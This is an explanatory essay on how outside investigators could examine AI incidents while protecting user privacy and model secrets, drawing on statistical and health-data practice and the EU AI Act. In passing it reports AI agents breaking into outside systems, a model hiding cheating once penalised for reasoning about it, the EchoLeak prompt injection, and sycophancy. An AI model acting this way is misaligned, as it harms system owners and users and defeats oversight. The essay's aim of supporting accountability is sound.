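# How outside investigators can examine AI incidents without exposing user data or model secrets

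## What investigators need to see and why it is guarded

An AI incident investigation examines what an AI system did in a harmful or unintended event, why it did so, and who was responsible. The event may be a death that followed months of conversation with a chatbot, or a break-in by an AI program that its makers meant to keep inside a closed test. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an incident, following the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment.

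The company that built or ran the AI system usually holds most of the evidence about an incident. Whoever holds the evidence is its custodian, and an AI company has reasons, some of them good, not to hand it over. The records contain users' private conversations, technical knowledge that rivals would pay for, and material that could help an attacker. Statistical agencies and health services have faced a similar problem for decades and have developed ways for outsiders to study confidential records without removing them. How much of that experience applies to AI depends on what the records are and whom their release would hurt.

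### Explaining one past event

Before a model's release, testers choose the questions, ask them as often as needed, and estimate how the model will probably behave. An investigator has to explain an incident that has already happened, in which a user or another program chose the questions.

Running the model again may not reproduce an incident, because language models usually pick their words partly at random and the company may have changed or retired the model since. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. An outside regulator can save only the exchanges and the version number that the provider reports, and then learns that the provider has already updated the model. With only that evidence, the regulator cannot prove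 that the model now available is the one that did the harm. Proof would require a verifiable, time-stamped record linking the behaviour to the exact model version, its settings and the documents it had consulted. The paper lists such a record among the things the field still lacks.

An investigation depends on what somebody chose to keep. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank AI evidence by how quickly it disappears. The contents of processor memory may last no longer than a single request. The full text the model was processing, known as its context window, usually vanishes too unless the serving system saved it. Logs, which record what the software did and when, are fairly easy to recover if someone had switched logging on. The model itself and its training data last longest. They are often the best evidence of a cause, but they usually stay with the developer, out of reach of whoever first noticed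 the harm.

Companies' data retention rules limit what investigators can see. Ezell and colleagues reported in August 2025 that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default, so an incident at one of those customers may leave no conversation to examine.

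### A conversation and a break-in

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. The core evidence is the prompts he typed and the replies he received over several months. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that the complaint also relies on records users would not normally see. According to the complaint, OpenAI's safety filter, separate software that scores messages for dangerous content, flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April 2025, yet the last image he uploaded scored zero for self-harm risk. ChatGPT's memory feature had also recorded his age.

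If those figures are right, the filter detected danger many times. It is harder to establish what the company had arranged to happen when it did, because the conversation alone doesn't show that. An investigator would need to see the rules that linked a flag to an action and speak to the people who wrote them. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI tested the model's safety almost entirely with isolated prompts, although the product encouraged long conversations, so an investigator would need the test records too. An amended complaint alleges that OpenAI relaxed its safeguards on self-harm conversations in the months before the death (Ostrovsky, 2025). Checking that claim requires a dated history of model versions and internal policies.

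OpenAI said in a court filing that a full reading of the same chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused the teenager's death, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The counts of 377 flags and more than 100 referrals can both be accurate, and investigators need the whole log, in order, to see which messages drew which response.

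The second kind of incident involves an AI agent, a model that can act through tools such as a web browser or a command line. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the models were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards for an evaluation, and that a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment let them reach the internet.

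The central document is the transcript, which records one run of an agent, including its inputs, actions, outputs and, where the company kept it, its reasoning. This reasoning, called the chain of thought, is text that a model writes before it answers or acts, and companies often hide it from users. A list of actions can show that an agent sent a command to a stranger's server, but it gives little indication of whether the agent had treated that server as part of the exercise. The chain of thought is the closest thing to direct evidence on that point, though it is imperfect. Ezell and colleagues warn that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, and they cite work in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour.

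Without the chain of thought, different explanations can fit the same facts. EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data from the assistant. Ezell and colleagues point out that the public advisories do not show whether the model mistook the hidden commands for a user's request or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Those two faults would probably need different repairs.

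After a break-in by AI agents, investigators also need evidence about what caused the behaviour. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models for dangerous abilities, listed what outside investigators should have. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the list includes the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts or the environments needed to reconstruct events, interviews with staff, and automated searches of the training data for similar episodes. METR wants to know, for instance, whether particular training runs had rewarded the misbehaviour.

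Even a company with access to all of this may struggle to explain an incident. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI could only hypothesize that several training changes that had each looked beneficial had combined badly.

### Whom disclosure would hurt

Each kind of evidence carries its own risks. The weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation.

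| Evidence | What it can show | Whom disclosure would hurt, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | What the user asked and what the system answered | The user, and anyone the user wrote about, by exposing matters of health, family or money |
| Agent transcript | Each action and its result | Owners of the systems the agent entered, whose passwords or weak points may appear; users whose files the agent read |
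| Chain of thought | How the model's written reasoning led up to an action | The company, because rivals can train models on it; the public, where it works through an attack |
| System prompt | Whether standing instructions pushed towards the harm | The company; the public, if the wording helps people get round the model's rules |
| Safety-filter logs | What the software detected, when and with what score | The user, since a flag can reveal a crisis; the public, since scores teach attackers how to stay below the threshold |
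| Version and change records | Which model and settings were live, and what had changed | The company, by revealing methods and plans |
| Weights | How the model behaves in new tests, and what happens inside it | The company, which loses its main asset; the public, because a thief can strip out safeguards |
| Training data and records | Whether training taught the behaviour | People whose details are in the data; the company |
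| Staff testimony and internal documents | Who knew, and who decided | Employees, who may fear for their jobs or face claims; the company |

The last column involves three separate interests: users' privacy, commercial secrecy and public safety. Companies often cite them together, but one way to distinguish them is to ask who could agree to disclosure.

Privacy belongs to the people in the records, and they or their families can sometimes waive it. OpenAI filed the Raine transcripts under seal, citing their sensitivity. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) later noted that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. Waiver is harder when the user and the injured person are different people. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that in April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to give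 a man's chat logs to the lawyers of a woman who says he stalked her. She could not waive his privacy, and the court did not need his consent to order disclosure to her lawyers, a much smaller audience than the public. Investigators can also protect privacy by removing names, reading only the relevant conversations and publishing totals instead of quotations.

Those measures do little to protect trade secrets. The company can consent to sharing its own secrets, but it fears that competitors will learn them. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that even ordinary access through an API, the interface through which outside software sends requests to a model, can let someone infer a model's characteristics, extract training data or train a cheaper imitation on its replies. Chain of thought is sensitive for similar reasons. OpenAI cited intellectual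 property when it allowed METR to publish only thirty raw snippets in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Confidentiality agreements can protect trade secrets reasonably well, and so can having investigators work on the company's premises. Delaying publication can also work, at least for a release date, which is no longer secret after the release.

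Public safety is different again, because the people at risk are outsiders whom nobody can ask for consent. Permission from the user and the company does not make a working method of attack safe to publish. The risk depends on how precise the published detail is and how well the investigator guards the rest. METR (2026) treats hidden chain of thought as sensitive, along with credentials that give access to models without their normal safeguards. It has learned that holding such material attracts thieves. In March 2026 someone stole one of its keys to publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of credits. In May attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models used AI agents to help probe its systems. During the same period a bug left some sensitive model outputs reachable from outside, though METR found no sign that the attackers had reached them.

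Model secrets are weights, code, training methods and other technical information whose disclosure would help competitors or attackers. The term therefore covers both commercial and security interests, and a company that invokes it should be able to say which one it means. A single agent transcript can involve both of these interests as well as user privacy, with a customer's email, proprietary reasoning and a usable exploit in different passages. It makes more sense to protect such a file passage by passage than to withhold all of it.

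### Secrecy as a shield

Confidentiality can also shield a company from blame, because the documents that would reveal its methods are often the ones that would show its mistakes. A record of changes to safety rules is commercially sensitive, but investigators would also look there for proof that the company had loosened the rules. METR's handling scheme puts information about internal incidents in its most sensitive class, alongside model architectures and training processes. This is prudent for an organisation guarding other people's data, but it shows how easily evidence of failure can become as restricted as trade secrets.

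Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after long exchanges with ChatGPT. Her estate says in its lawsuit that OpenAI declined to hand over the full chat history, according to Fortune (2025). The chats already public contained no specific discussion of the killing. Such a refusal could rest on privacy, since the account was the son's, but whatever the motive, it would leave her estate unable to check what the chatbot told him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the son's estate has also filed a federal suit, which a judge allowed to continue in April 2026. It would therefore be hard to argue that his side wants the matter left alone.

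Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential, but think outsiders are still right to distrust companies that evaluate themselves. Both points seem correct. A fair test of any refusal to share information is whether a narrower restriction would protect the same person equally well. For example, a custodian worried about revealing a user's name can remove the name, and should give another reason if it still withholds the record.

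### Who investigates

An outside regulator acts for the public and may have legal powers to demand evidence, but in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's scheme it typically starts with only "black-box" access, meaning inputs, outputs and timing. A firm that deploys somebody else's model has "grey-box" access, which adds logs, system prompts and transcripts. "White-box" access requires the weights and training records. Investigators tend to be more confident in their findings at each higher level of access.

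A court expert examines evidence for a judge or for one side in a lawsuit. The expert sees what the court orders the parties to produce and may have to keep much of it sealed. Demand for such experts is likely to grow. According to OpenAI, a California court has coordinated several of the mental-health cases over ChatGPT into a single proceeding. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation that represents families, announced three more suits in October 2026.

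A contracted auditor works under an agreement with the company. Brundage and colleagues want these auditors to have deep, secure access to non-public information, and they ask for disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods between industry and auditing jobs. Some contracted auditors are embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access to its internal systems. Anthropic said it planned to work with METR, a contracted auditor in this broad sense, on an independent review of its models' break-ins. A company usually decides whether to invite contracted auditors, and the contract sets what they may see and say.

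An independent researcher has no such contract. They work from published conversations, court papers, records that users donate and tests on the public version of a model, and they need nobody's permission to publish their conclusions. Goyal and colleagues describe the choice as a spectrum, from a few embedded evaluators who see a great deal to many outside auditors who are more independent of the company but see less.

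## How statistical agencies and health services let outsiders use confidential records

Statistical offices also have to decide how much outsiders may see, and on what terms. In 2003 the board of the UK Office for National Statistics (ONS) considered a proposal for a research data centre, where academics could analyse sensitive individual records under the office's control. The proposal came with a short framework for weighing the risks. Statistical offices and health services in many countries now use this framework, called the Five Safes, to design such facilities and explain them to the public.

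### The Five Safes

ONS began with four headings (projects, people, settings and outputs) and had added a fifth, data, by 2008, according to Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*. A New Zealand researcher later suggested the name. Each heading stands for a question that a custodian should answer before letting anyone in:

- Safe projects: is this an appropriate use of the data? Reviewers consider the purpose, the law, the ethics, the benefit to society and what will happen to the data afterwards.
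- Safe people: can the custodian trust these users? That depends on their skills and training, and on whether they are likely to follow procedures.
- Safe settings: how well does the workplace, physical or electronic, prevent unauthorised use, and would it catch an honest mistake?
- Safe data: do the records contain enough detail for the project, and no more than it needs?
- Safe outputs: could the results reveal something confidential about a person or a business?

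Ritchie, in *The ‘Five Safes’*, advises custodians to take the questions one at a time, assuming for the moment that they can solve the others. For example, a panel can decide whether a study is a proper use of tax records before settling which computers the researchers will use. Separating the questions keeps specialists from steering every discussion towards their own field. The custodian then looks at all five answers together and decides whether the whole arrangement is acceptable.

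Each heading is a matter of degree, so the word "safe" is misleading. Ritchie compares the choice to eating out, in that a Michelin-starred restaurant and a cheap café can both provide a good meal, with very different mixtures of price, quality and speed. HDR UK's *Five Safe Framework*, from Britain's national institute for health data research, likewise treats the five as adjustable controls, so a custodian who loosens one can tighten another. Green and Ritchie illustrate this with a single dataset that a custodian releases in three ways.

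| Form of release | Projects | People | Settings | Outputs | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open file on the internet | No control | No control | No control | No control | Full anonymisation |
| Download under licence | Online application | Licence terms | Online guidance | No control | Much detail removed, such as geography |
| Secure facility | Application with human review | Compulsory training | Isolated environment | Staff review every result | Only direct identifiers, such as names, removed |

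An incident investigator will usually need something like the secure facility, because the detail that the other two forms remove is often the evidence. Keeping that detail requires strict control under every other heading.

The Five Safes framework leaves the decisions to the custodian. Green and Ritchie call one UK government organisation's claim to be "Five Safes compliant" meaningless, and they accept that a careless custodian can reduce the five questions to box-ticking. If an AI company announced a Five Safes arrangement for investigators, the public would learn very little unless the company also explained how strict it was on each question and who had made that judgement.

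### From application to results

The United States has the most formal system of research data centres, which give researchers access to confidential records from the Census Bureau and other federal agencies. The Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* listed 37 centres in February 2026, most of them on college campuses or inside Federal Reserve Banks.

Applicants start by submitting a proposal. Under the Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*, it must have a statistical purpose, benefit the Bureau's own programmes and show that public data would not be enough. At least two subject experts read each proposal, and other staff check the policy issues, the risk of disclosure and whether the data exist. The Bureau allows up to 12 weeks for this review. A request for data from several agencies is likely to take longer, and the Congressional Research Service's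 *Census Bureau Data* (2025) gives a range of 12 to 24 weeks.

Vetting comes next. The researcher applies for Special Sworn Status, which places an outsider under the same secrecy law as the Bureau's employees. This involves fingerprints, a background investigation and an interview. Applicants must have lived in the United States for 36 of the previous 60 months, and the Bureau tells them to allow at least three to four months. They also take training in data protection every year. Under FSRDC's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026), the centres' guide for users, anyone who discloses confidential information faces a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both. The duty of confidentiality lasts for the rest of the researcher's life. (The census statute itself sets the maximum fine at $5,000. The Congressional Research Service explains that a general federal law on fines may override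 it.)

Researchers work in a locked laboratory, on terminals that have no hard drives and connect to the Bureau's servers. They have no internet or email there and may not bring in a laptop or memory stick. They may not hold the door for a colleague who has forgotten a badge. Until the Bureau clears a result, they cannot take out handwritten notes of it or even tell an outsider whether an effect was positive or negative. Some experienced researchers can work remotely on some of the data, but newcomers start in the laboratory.

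Before any result leaves the system, staff check that it does not reveal confidential facts, a step called output checking. The Bureau advises researchers to allow six weeks for this. It also refuses to release results that fall outside the project's approved scope. Researchers must leave behind a technical report with enough detail for another authorised person to repeat the work. This report may contain confidential figures and stays inside the system. An AI investigation could do the same. A public report that has to omit a decisive passage is easier to trust if a second investigator can test a confidential version.

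Access takes time, and researchers often have to pay for it. The Census Bureau doesn't charge them directly, but the institutions that host the centres often do. The University of Pennsylvania's *Data Access Fees* puts the customary charge at $15,000 to $20,000 per project per year, although universities that belong to a centre's consortium often pay for their own staff. Agencies may add their own fees. The Bureau of Economic Analysis set a fee of $7,744 for the first year of a project approved in fiscal year 2027. The National Center for Health Statistics charges at least $3,000 per project and may add $1,800 for the sworn-status application, according to the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Network Fees*. Researchers who want to link outside records about individuals to Census Bureau data can expect to pay at least $25,000 per dataset, at 2024 prices.

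In Britain, the ONS Secure Research Service follows much the same sequence with lighter vetting. ONS counted 868 current projects in July 2026, 254 of which had started in the previous twelve months. ADR UK, the partnership that funds much of the service's work on linked government records, reports more than 6,000 accredited researchers, about 1,900 of them active at any one time, in *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025).

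In the year to September 2026, applications took a median of 50 working days to approve, and the data took a median of 17 more to reach the researcher, according to the service's own figures. ONS accredits people separately from projects, so an applicant can pursue both at once. Some researchers may work from an office or from home if their employer has signed a connection agreement and remote access to the data is permitted. The UK Statistics Authority publishes the names of accredited researchers and projects. ONS can reopen a closed project, with its files unchanged, if a journal's reviewers ask for more analysis.

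### Running code on patients' records

The ONS service is also a trusted research environment, a controlled physical or remote facility where approved people can analyse confidential records but cannot take them out. Health services have built many of these. Most let researchers look at individual records with the names removed. OpenSAFELY, a platform launched in 2020 to study Covid-19 using the records of general practitioners in England, does not let researchers look at individual records, even with the names removed.

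An OpenSAFELY researcher starts by writing code that defines which patients to include, which facts to extract about them and what analysis to perform. The researcher tests the code on dummy data, which are invented records with the same structure as the real ones. The researcher can do this on an ordinary computer because the files contain nothing confidential. When the code runs properly, the researcher submits it to the platform, which runs it on the real records inside the secure systems where they are already stored. Staff check the resulting tables and charts before releasing them. A public log records every job, so anyone can see which project ran code on patients' records and when.

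In code-to-data access, the investigator submits analysis code, the custodian's system runs it, and only checked results come back. OpenSAFELY's *Safe data access* describes the platform in terms of the Five Safes, but the platform relies more on the setting than a Census laboratory does. Census researchers can read the records, so the Census Bureau relies heavily on oaths, background checks and the threat of prison. OpenSAFELY's researchers also need training, but they never see a patient's record and so cannot copy it from the screen.

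The design still depends on people reviewing the outputs, because a dishonest or careless programmer could write code that prints individual records instead of totals. Dummy data shows whether code will run, but not whether doctors recorded a condition the way the researcher assumed. A researcher who cannot browse the real records has to discover such mismatches through odd totals and failed jobs.

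When a custodian keeps its access log private, misuse is found only if the custodian looks for it. OpenSAFELY's public log lets patients, journalists and other researchers look too. They cannot judge every line of code, but they can ask why a project that claimed to study vaccines ran an analysis of something else.

The European Union is making secure facilities a general rule for research on health records. Its European Health Data Space regulation came into force in 2025, and most of the rules on research and other secondary uses will apply from March 2029. Researchers will apply to a national body for a permit and then work in what the regulation calls a secure processing environment, which is essentially a trusted research environment. Only the people named in the permit may enter, the operator must log what they do, and they may download only results that contain no personal data. In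 *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026) draw on events at UK Biobank to argue that such legal rules will need practical accountability for what happens after access begins.

### How UK Biobank's records got out

UK Biobank holds health information about half a million volunteers and has approved more than 20,000 scientists to use it. When it opened to researchers in 2012, it let them download the records, without names or addresses, to their own institutions' computers. Researchers signed a contract that set the terms of use and required them to delete the data when they finished. This was then the usual way to share research data.

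Some of those researchers later published the data online by mistake. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026) describes one file containing millions of dated hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 participants. By April 2026, the privacy researcher Cynddl had counted 110 takedown notices from UK Biobank to GitHub, a website where programmers share code (*UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*). The notices covered 197 collections of code by 170 developers.

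UK Biobank told its volunteers that there had been no hack or data breach, and that the scientists responsible were a small proportion of those with access. Nobody had broken in, but that is limited comfort to a volunteer whose diagnoses were on a public website. Three of the five protections had failed: the scientists were careless, the data was on a computer that UK Biobank did not control, and nobody checked the outputs before publication.

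By then UK Biobank had already changed its system. It had launched a cloud platform in 2020, and from mid-2024 it required nearly all researchers to analyse the data there. They could still download their results. The rules forbade them to include individual participants' records, and technical controls restricted such downloads, but nobody inspected the files they downloaded.

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was offering its records for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. UK Biobank (2026) found more than 160 related listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered consultancy or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer participants' records, and one of these advertised data on all 500,000 volunteers. UK Biobank traced the three to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In one case the lead researcher said a postgraduate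 who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login. In another, a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account. UK Biobank banned the institutions involved. It believes nobody bought the records, although a contractor it had hired obtained one dataset that appeared to contain them.

The same three protections failed again, on a platform that UK Biobank had introduced to strengthen them. People without approval used other people's accounts, the setting let them in and let them export files, and no output check stopped the files. Project approval had worked as designed but did not prevent this, because the projects were genuine. The fifth protection, the limited detail in the data, held at least in part, since the files contained no names, addresses or NHS numbers. Once the files had been exported, this was the only protection left, and UK Biobank's own review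 found a lack of hard evidence on how easily someone could identify people from such data.

The case shows a weakness in the idea that strength under one heading can make up for weakness under another. UK Biobank had a contract, an approval process and a controlled platform to compensate for the missing output check. But all three depended on the user being the person who had signed up and on that person keeping a promise, so a borrowed login defeated them all. Green and Ritchie criticise a statistical analysis of the framework for treating the five headings as independent, and UK Biobank's experience supports their criticism. Anyone judging an arrangement for AI investigators should ask which protections would still work if one approved person turned out to be dishonest.

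UK Biobank suspended the platform at the government's request. Murray (2026) confirmed the pause to the House of Commons on 23 April in *2026 Statement on UK Biobank Data*, and UK Biobank's *A message for researchers* shows that the platform was still closed after the review came out in June. UK Biobank plans to check outputs by hand before it reopens the platform and to automate the checks from early 2027. It expects a repeat to be impossible then. This seems too confident, because checking exported files doesn't stop people from sharing logins or photographing records on a screen.

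The new check also doesn't cover copies that researchers downloaded in earlier years. UK Biobank now intends to make institutions confirm that they have deleted data from finished projects, and it intends to audit some of them. Inoue and Viberg Johansson argue more broadly that a custodian's duty continues after it approves access. They want technical measures such as access logs to be combined with an institution that is accountable for what users do later. UK Biobank had logs from mid-2024 onward, but it had to get archived copies from the platform's supplier after the incident, and it warned that they might be incomplete.

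### Studying one event instead of a population

Research data centres are meant for studying groups. Federal law lets researchers use Census records only for statistical purposes, and not to make decisions about a particular person or business. The Census Bureau also prohibits commercial, regulatory and enforcement uses. Individual census returns cannot be used as evidence in a lawsuit or official proceeding without the consent of whoever supplied them.

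An AI incident investigation would fail nearly all of those tests. It asks what one system did, often to one person, and its findings may go to a regulator or a court. The census rules make sense because people and businesses answer the Bureau's questions on a promise of confidentiality and might stop if the Bureau broke it. Chatbot users have not received the same promise, and sometimes the user or the user's family wants the investigation. A facility for AI incidents would need its own definition of a permitted use, because the statistical definition would rule out the investigations the facility was meant to support.

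Removing identifying details also helps less with chatbot conversations, because they are almost entirely free text. Before UK Biobank gives data to researchers, it removes free-text fields in clinical notes, along with details such as rare occupations, because they could identify someone indirectly. Without the text of a conversation, an investigator would have dates, message lengths and safety-filter scores, which may show that something went wrong but not what the chatbot said. When investigators need to read the conversation, the data holder can do little under the safe-data heading beyond removing names and irrelevant passages, so protection has to come mostly from controls on people, settings and outputs.

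The release rules need to change for the same reason. The Census Bureau will never release information about a particular individual, household or business, but the most important finding in an AI incident may be a single reply or the moment an agent decided to continue.

ONS lets researchers use machine learning to produce ordinary tables, charts, reports and code, but it does not let them bring in a model file or take one out. An incident investigator may have to run the model that caused the harm, which requires a different kind of workspace. That workspace might use a hardware enclave, a protected area of a processor that keeps data in memory encrypted so that even the machine's owner cannot read it.

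Some questions about a single event are still statistical, and the older methods suit them well. In the Raine case, an investigator would want to know how unusual the alleged 377 self-harm flags were, what the company did about other accounts with as many, and whether the rate of flags changed after an update to the model. The investigator could get the answers from code that runs on the company's logs and returns only totals, without reading the conversations of thousands of people who had nothing to do with the case.

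The same approach would suit some of the work that METR proposed after the break-in at Hugging Face, such as searching training data for similar episodes. It suits the early stages of an investigation less well, when investigators don't yet know what they are looking for. A researcher using OpenSAFELY can define heart failure before seeing any records, but someone trying to explain why a group of AI agents attacked an outside company may have to read many transcripts before knowing what to count.

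### When the custodian is under investigation

The Census Bureau chooses the research projects, defines their scope and checks their results. Under the FSRDC handbook, nobody has a right to sworn status, and the Bureau admits researchers to further its own work. These wide powers are easier to accept because the Bureau usually has little to gain or lose from what a study finds about wages or business closures.

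An AI company with the same powers over an inquiry into its own conduct could seriously damage that inquiry without breaking any rules. It could reject a proposal because it offered the company no benefit. It could also approve a narrow question about one model version, then withhold a finding about the previous version because it was outside the approved scope. Outsiders would see only the application form and the review panel, so the process would look orderly to them.

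The Bureau may also give sworn status to people whom US federal law requires to audit, inspect or investigate the Bureau's own activities. They take on the same duty of secrecy as other outsiders, but they come because a law requires it, not because their work fits the Bureau's research plans. This is a closer model for AI incidents than an ordinary research project because it separates the decision to investigate from the rules for handling confidential records. An AI company can reasonably have a large say in those rules.

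UK Biobank's review is an example of a custodian examining itself. The chair of its audit and risk committee led the review, the chairs of its access and ethics committees were members of the review committee, and its top lawyer was secretary. The review committee also included two external members of UK Biobank's information governance committee and took advice from an independent risk expert. It interviewed every member of the executive team and two volunteers whom the head of participant engagement had identified.

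Opinions of the report differ sharply. *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again*, by the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, calls it "neither comprehensive nor forensic". An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre considers it comprehensive and praises the committee for looking beyond the immediate cause to matters such as access rules and old downloads. The report is candid in places. It includes an apology, says that UK Biobank was too slow to police researchers, and acknowledges that the account of the leaks relies heavily on what the hospitals said, which UK Biobank could not independently verify.

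Candour of this kind is valuable, but readers cannot tell whether the committee left something out. An AI company's report on its own incident has the same limitation. Even if the company was completely honest, an outsider with access to the evidence would need to confirm it.

Code-to-data access needs adjusting for the same reason. The organisations that hold general practitioners' records for OpenSAFELY have no obvious interest in whether a particular medicine turns out to be harmful. But if an AI company ran an investigator's code on its own logs, the investigator would have to trust it to include all the relevant logs and return the true result. A public record of jobs would show what the investigator had asked and when, so the company could not quietly ignore an awkward request, but it would not show whether someone had removed logs beforehand. The record might also need to be published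 after a delay, because a search for signs of a particular attack could alert other attackers to a weakness that the company had not yet fixed.

### Approval in months, evidence that lasts for days

A typical ONS project takes about thirteen weeks to get from application to data. In the United States, a researcher could spend up to twelve weeks on the proposal, three or four months on vetting and six weeks waiting for cleared results. That adds up to seven months or more, not counting the analysis.

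AI evidence may not last that long. Under its 30-day default, Anthropic would delete records before the median application for them received an answer, if the process were as slow as the ONS one. UK Biobank responded to the Xianyu listings much faster than it usually works with researchers. A response team met within two hours of the first warning. Within three days UK Biobank had written to three hospitals and notified the data protection regulator, and within nine days it had closed the platform.

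A lot of the delay at research data centres comes from work that has little to do with the specific project. Investigators could complete background checks, training and confidentiality agreements before an incident. The American system makes this difficult, because applicants can submit their background paperwork only after the Bureau has approved a project that requires it. The British system is more helpful, because ONS already has thousands of accredited researchers, and accreditation under the same law can also give them access to other trusted research environments. An AI scheme could keep a smaller group of vetted investigators on call, with a workspace that they and the company had already tested.

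Advance vetting would remove only part of the delay. The median ONS approval takes 33 working days, excluding the time that applications spend with researchers. Some of the data belong to other bodies, whose consent can take several weeks or longer. An incident scheme would also have to settle most questions about access beforehand, by agreeing which kinds of event justify it and who can approve it within a day or two. A company can preserve the evidence even sooner, by ceasing to delete the relevant records before anyone has decided who may read them.

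Sending files to investigators is the quickest way to help them, but it is risky. UK Biobank did this for twelve years and is still trying to recover from the consequences. If an emergency leaves less time to review the project, the Five Safes imply tighter controls elsewhere: investigators who have already passed their checks, a workspace that they cannot copy files out of, and a person who checks every result before it leaves.

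## Obtaining the authority to look

Vetted investigators with a tested workspace still need a right to see the evidence. A regulator can use its statutory powers, a party to a lawsuit can ask a court to order disclosure, and anyone can ask the company to agree. In the United States, the first two routes overlap. Consumer-protection statutes let state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, issue subpoenas on their own authority, but they need a judge to enforce a subpoena if a company refuses to comply.

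| | Statute (EU AI Act) | Subpoena or court order | Company's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Parties to a lawsuit; attorneys general and some federal agencies | Anyone the company accepts |
| What it reaches | Documents, information and the model | Documents, data and sworn testimony | Whatever the contract allows |
| How fast | Weeks for documents, probably longer for a model | About a month for a first answer, far longer if the company resists | Days or weeks |
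| Confidentiality | Duties in the Act itself | Usually a judge's protective order | Terms of the contract |
| If the company refuses | Fines, and limits on selling the model | Court sanctions | Usually nothing except bad publicity |

Officials and investigators have tried all three on OpenAI since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the incident shows fairly well what each can achieve.

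### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act includes powers specifically for investigating general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, exercises these powers. Providers of these models have had obligations under the Act since August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

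Article 91 lets the Office demand the technical documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. Each request must state its purpose and set a deadline. If the answers are inadequate, or if the Office is investigating a risk that could affect the Union as a whole, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It must first consult a board of national representatives. It can then require access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

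An outside investigator's best chance of using the Act is to become one of those experts. A scientific panel that advises the Office can also prompt an inquiry by sending the Office a formal alert. A university, a journalist or the victim of a break-in can pass information to the Office but cannot use these powers to demand anything from the company.

A provider that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or withholds access to its model risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman reminded companies of this on 11 September when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents.

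The articles on general-purpose models give the Office no power to interview employees or search offices. Where one company makes both the model and the product built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, Article 75 gives the Office the powers of a product-safety authority, including unannounced inspections. Those powers concern products on the market, so they would be more useful after a death linked to a chatbot than after a failed internal test.

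Under Article 78's confidentiality rules, officials and their experts must protect trade secrets and source code, request only the data they strictly need, keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion helps protect privacy, but it could prevent a second investigator from checking the first one's work. The Office would have to decide early how long it needs to keep an incident file.

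Companies also have to report some incidents without waiting for a request. Under Article 55, the makers of the most capable models must tell the Office about serious incidents without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for a first report. They range from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for serious harm to health or property, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories also promise to keep their incident records for at least five years. (Article 73 has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants,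 but a model in a hacking test would not normally be one.)

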